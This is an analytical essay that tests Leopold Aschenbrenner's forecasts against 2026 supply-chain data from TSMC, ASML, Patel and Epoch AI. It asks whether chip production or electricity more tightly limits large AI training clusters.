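Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit AI clusters before chips did. By 2026 logic wafers and memory had become the tighter limit worldwide, although a lack of power still delays individual sites. A developer looking for 10 gigawatts in one place by 2028 would probably have more trouble finding the power than the chips.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

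Situational Awareness argues that chip supply could expand more easily than electricity supply. AI used less than 10 percent of TSMC's leading-edge wafers in 2024, so AI companies could get many more by outbidding other customers. Phones alone made up close to half of leading-edge demand. Packaging and memory were already scarce, but Aschenbrenner thought manufacturers could expand them fairly easily. American electricity generation, by contrast, had grown barely 5 percent in a decade, and long-term contracts tied up most of the existing supply. A developer might wait a year for chips, but much longer for power, land and permits.

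According to a footnote in Situational Awareness, AI could strain the power supply before it strains the fabs, because phone chips sit idle most of the time while data center chips run near full power around the clock. Aschenbrenner credits the point to the researcher Carl Shulman. The 35 H100s from one wafer draw 35 kilowatts at Aschenbrenner's allowance of one kilowatt each. The same wafer might make 600 phone chips. If each phone uses 15 watt-hours of battery a day, all 600 phones average less than 0.4 kilowatts, screens included. By this rough calculation, moving a wafer from phones to AI multiplies the electricity its chips use by about a hundred, without using any more silicon.

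Aschenbrenner thought the power problem could be solved. He proposed running the 100-gigawatt cluster on natural gas from about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months. But by his own figures of 0.01 billion cubic feet a day per well and 0.13 kilowatt-hours per cubic foot, those wells would supply only 65 gigawatts. The full 100 would take about 1,850 wells and 15 months of drilling. That is still quick, and he recognized that building the turbines would be harder than finding the gas.

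### Whether the chip industry still has slack

The 10 percent figure was right for 2024, but AI could use up that slack only once. AI now takes just under 60 percent of N3 wafers. Patel says that phone and PC makers have no more capacity to give up and that Nvidia has become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, phones brought in 21 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter, and high-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68 percent.

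Using the N3 wafers that remain for phones would add little. At Patel's 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, the 437,000 meant for phones in 2026 would make enough Rubins for 8 gigawatts. Expensive memory is reducing phone sales, which Patel projects will drop from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. But he expects the cuts to be mainly in cheaper models, which probably use few N3 wafers.

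TSMC's 7-nanometer lines are another possible source of chips. Patel thinks AI companies might eventually want them, but the chips would be worse than their raw speed suggests. He estimates that Blackwell outperforms the H100 generation by about 20 times when running DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second. Much of that gain comes from moving data faster, and a new 7-nanometer design could match only some of it.

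Aschenbrenner was mostly right that packaging would be easy to expand, but memory has been harder.

### How many factories TSMC would need

Aschenbrenner's other figures give a smaller number than the "dozens" of new Gigafabs he expected TSMC to need:

100,000 wafers a month × 12 months × 35 H100s per wafer = 42 million H100s a year

The 420 million H100-equivalents in his 2030 row would therefore take ten plants, and a billion would take two dozen. Making Rubins instead wouldn't change the answer much. A plant of that size could supply 7.7 million Rubins a year. If each is worth five H100s, the 420 million would take about 11 plants, or 6 if the comparison uses 8-bit precision. "Dozens" fits better as a count of the smaller phases that TSMC builds one at a time. Ten Gigafabs are 40 phases of 25,000 wafers a month each.

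Ten Gigafabs would still be an enormous expansion. Together they would start a million wafers a month, and Patel says no company makes that many on any one process today.

His price of $20 billion per plant looks too low for N3 or N2. Published figures don't give a direct price for a plant of this size, but the cost of its lithography machines sets a minimum. The finest patterns on a chip require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes the machines that print with it. Patel says an N3 wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. Each machine handles 75 wafers an hour, runs 90 percent of the time and costs $300 million to $400 million. With 730 hours in a month, the plant needs:

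(100,000 × 20) ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 730) = 41 machines

Those machines alone would cost $12 billion to $16 billion. Patel also says EUV accounts for about 28 percent of the cost of a finished N3 wafer. If EUV makes up a similar share of the plant's cost, the whole plant would cost $44 billion to $58 billion.

TSMC's budget is consistent with a price in that range. The company plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and TrendForce's figures show its N3 and N2 capacity rising by about 75,000 wafers a month that year. The comparison is rough because part of the budget pays for packaging and for plants that will open later.

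Aschenbrenner overestimates the number of plants and underestimates the price of each, but the two errors nearly cancel. His two dozen plants at $20 billion each would cost $480 billion, while ten at $44 billion to $58 billion each would cost $440 billion to $580 billion. His total of over $1 trillion, which includes memory, packaging and networking, is still plausible.

### How fast TSMC would have to grow

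His estimate of TSMC's growth also holds up. In his table, AI alone needs four times TSMC's 2024 leading-edge capacity by 2030. If other customers keep what they had, TSMC needs about five times its 2024 capacity:

5^(1/6) − 1 = 31 percent growth a year

Aschenbrenner wrote that TSMC had roughly doubled in the previous five years, which is about 15 percent a year, and would have to expand at least twice as fast. The required 31 percent a year is just over twice that rate. But he measured the past doubling by revenue, which rises with prices as well as output. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that TSMC told investors its capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. Measured in wafers, TSMC would have to grow about four times as fast as before.

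TSMC has so far nearly kept up with 31 percent annual growth in leading-edge wafers. The estimate of 5.0 million N5, N3 and N2 wafers for 2026 is 1.7 times the 3.0 million that Aschenbrenner counted for 2024, about what two years of growth at that rate would give. Continued growth at 31 percent a year from the 2024 count would require 8.8 million wafers in 2028. Current expansion plans could bring N3 and N2 to about 6 million, and N5 could add at most 2.2 million, so TSMC would fall slightly behind.

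### Epoch AI's estimate from 2024

In August 2024, Epoch AI used different methods and reached the same conclusion as Aschenbrenner. It studied whether the computation used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and compared four possible limits: power, chips, training data, and the delays in passing information through a very large model. It concluded that growth could probably continue, and that power would run short first, followed by chips.

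Its 2030 training run needed far less electricity than Aschenbrenner's cluster. Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with about 27 megawatts of power. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long:

27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) = about 6 gigawatts

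The run would use almost 20 million H100-equivalents, a fifth as many as Aschenbrenner's cluster, at about 0.3 kilowatts each instead of one.

The study then estimated how much power and how many chips one developer could get.

| Limit in 2030 | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | — | 1–5 GW |
| Power across several US sites | 8 GW | 2–45 GW |
| Chips for one training run | 100 million H100-equivalents | 20–400 million |

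Epoch AI reached its figure of 8 gigawatts by assuming that American data centers would grow from about 40 gigawatts of capacity to 90. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI, and the leading company could devote about a quarter of that to one training run. Epoch AI expected packaging and HBM to limit chip production more than wafers would, and leading-edge wafer output to grow by 5 to 20 percent a year. It estimated that there would be enough chips for a training run more than four times as large as the one it thought likely overall.

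The ranking depended on Epoch AI's cautious assumption that the power supply would grow only as much as utilities and analysts were already forecasting. Epoch AI thought a developer could get much more power by paying for new plants three to five years ahead. It estimated that by 2030 power would add about 40 percent to the cost of the chips.

Developers have since been willing to pay. Patel estimates that the United States is adding about 20 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026, two thirds of what Epoch AI expected AI to have there in 2030. Wafer output has also beaten the forecast. TSMC's output would have reached 3.2 million wafers in 2026, instead of about 5.0 million, if it had grown 20 percent a year from the study's starting point of 2.2 million. Chips still became scarce because demand grew faster than the supply of either power or chips.

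### Why chips became the tighter limit

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues wrote that the industry had entered a "silicon shortage phase". Earlier shortages had been in packaging and data center power. By then, the largest cloud companies wanted to spend more but couldn't get enough advanced logic and memory chips.

They partly blame late investment. The AI buildout began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. Aschenbrenner had warned that the biggest obstacle might be TSMC "not even trying", because it expected its AI business to grow by only 50 percent a year. Patel describes the same caution throughout the supply chain, with each supplier building somewhat less than its customers say they need.

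The chip shortage was hard to fix because fabs take so long to build. Patel puts construction at two to three years for a fab and less than one for a data center. He expects the main limit on fabs to be cleanroom space in 2026 and 2027, and EUV machines by 2028 or 2029.

### Lithography machines per gigawatt

Patel's estimate starts from the wafers in a gigawatt of Rubins. At 20 passes each, the 55,000 N3 wafers need 1.1 million passes through an EUV machine. The N5 and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million:

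2 million passes ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours a year) = 3.4 machines

Patel estimates that making a gigawatt of AI chips takes about 3.5 of ASML's EUV lithography machines working for a year. Chipmakers now have 250 to 300 of these machines. ASML can make about 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and Patel expects it to make a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, which would bring the total to about 700 in 2030. If all of them were used for AI, they could make 200 gigawatts of chips a year.

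Making the chips for a 10-gigawatt cluster would occupy 35 machines for a year, and a 100-gigawatt cluster would occupy 350, or half the world's total. The 2030 cluster in the Rubin-by-compute case draws 57 gigawatts and would need 200 machines. If developers count H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision, 11 million Rubins are enough, and making them would need only about 110 machines.

EUV machines are exceptionally hard to build, which limits production more than money does. The machines needed for one gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for the data center. An EUV machine's light source hits falling droplets of tin with a laser three times, and the light then reflects off a series of nearly perfect mirrors, most of them made by the German company Zeiss. Patel says that the supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies and that Zeiss probably has fewer than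 1,000 people doing this work.

Patel's forecast of 700 machines now looks a little low. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. If those increases apply to EUV machines, ASML would make about 118 in 2028, more than Patel expected for 2030. Even with no growth after that, the world would have around 790 machines in 2030, and making chips for the 100-gigawatt cluster would occupy 44 percent of them for a year.

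Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand". Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

Patel also left improvements in the machines out of his count for simplicity. ASML is raising the power of the light source, which lets each machine process more wafers. Memory makers hope to switch around the end of the decade to DRAM with vertically stacked cells, which would produce many more bits from each EUV pass. Either change would let the same machines supply chips for more gigawatts.

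### TSMC's shortage and expansion

In June 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described shortages of almost everything. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," he said at a news conference (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). TSMC couldn't get enough chipmaking equipment, and the equipment makers blamed shortages of components. DIGITIMES reported that Wei named electricity and semiconductor capacity as the main bottlenecks for AI. He told shareholders that it would be a long time before TSMC could meet demand (Morales, 2026, *It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand*).

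By October, TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction. Wallstreetcn's transcript lists 13 plants planned in Taiwan over the next few years, for advanced chips and packaging, and five or six abroad. TSMC also expects its N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. It doesn't normally add capacity to a process that has reached its target, but it has made an exception for N3:

| New N3 plant | Start of volume production |
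|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second plant | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional plant | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second plant | 2028 |

Wei also said on the October call that TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centers, and that they reported the cloud companies were well prepared. 박 adds that TSMC still expected demand to exceed supply after allowing for electricity and its customers' finances, and expected a tighter market in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC benefits when investors believe demand is strong. But it would also be left with idle fabs if its customers couldn't power their chips, so it has good reason to check carefully.

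### Where power still causes delays

*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) explains that the United States has enough electricity overall, but developers struggle to get it to the right place. *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026) reports that electricity is delaying some projects more than land or chips are. The delays depend heavily on whether a developer needs new grid infrastructure.

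| What a developer or supplier has to build | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | Under 1 year to 3 years | Patel, Mercer |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | About 2 years | Situational Awareness |
| Chip fab | 2–3 years | Patel |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years | Epoch AI |
| Transmission line | About 10 years | Epoch AI |

A developer that generates its own electricity from gas can have power before a new fab would be ready, but one that needs a new transmission line will probably wait longer than the fab takes to build. Many developers are therefore buying turbines, and Patel says Google has already paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

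*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that up to half of the data center capacity due in 2026 could arrive late. Power shortages don't explain every delay, since construction and equipment also hold sites up. But chips can't run until their site is ready, so a company can have the chips it needs and still be short of usable computing capacity.

Measured in gigawatts, the chip and power limits are fairly close. AI's share of N3 output in 2026, about 1.15 million wafers, would make enough Rubin chips to use 21 gigawatts. In 2027 AI should get about 2.3 million wafers, enough for 42 gigawatts. If 72 percent of those chips went to the United States, as in recent years, they would need 30 gigawatts of new power. For comparison, the country added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas plants a year between 2000 and 2010, according to Epoch AI.

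If TSMC and the memory makers expand as planned, power could therefore become the tighter limit again before 2030. Aschenbrenner's 100-gigawatt cluster would need as much generating capacity as the United States added in four years of that gas boom. Gillett cites a projection by Epoch AI and an energy research institute that all the world's AI computing would draw 100 gigawatts in 2030 if growth continued at its 2025 rate, which is as much as Aschenbrenner's cluster would draw by itself.
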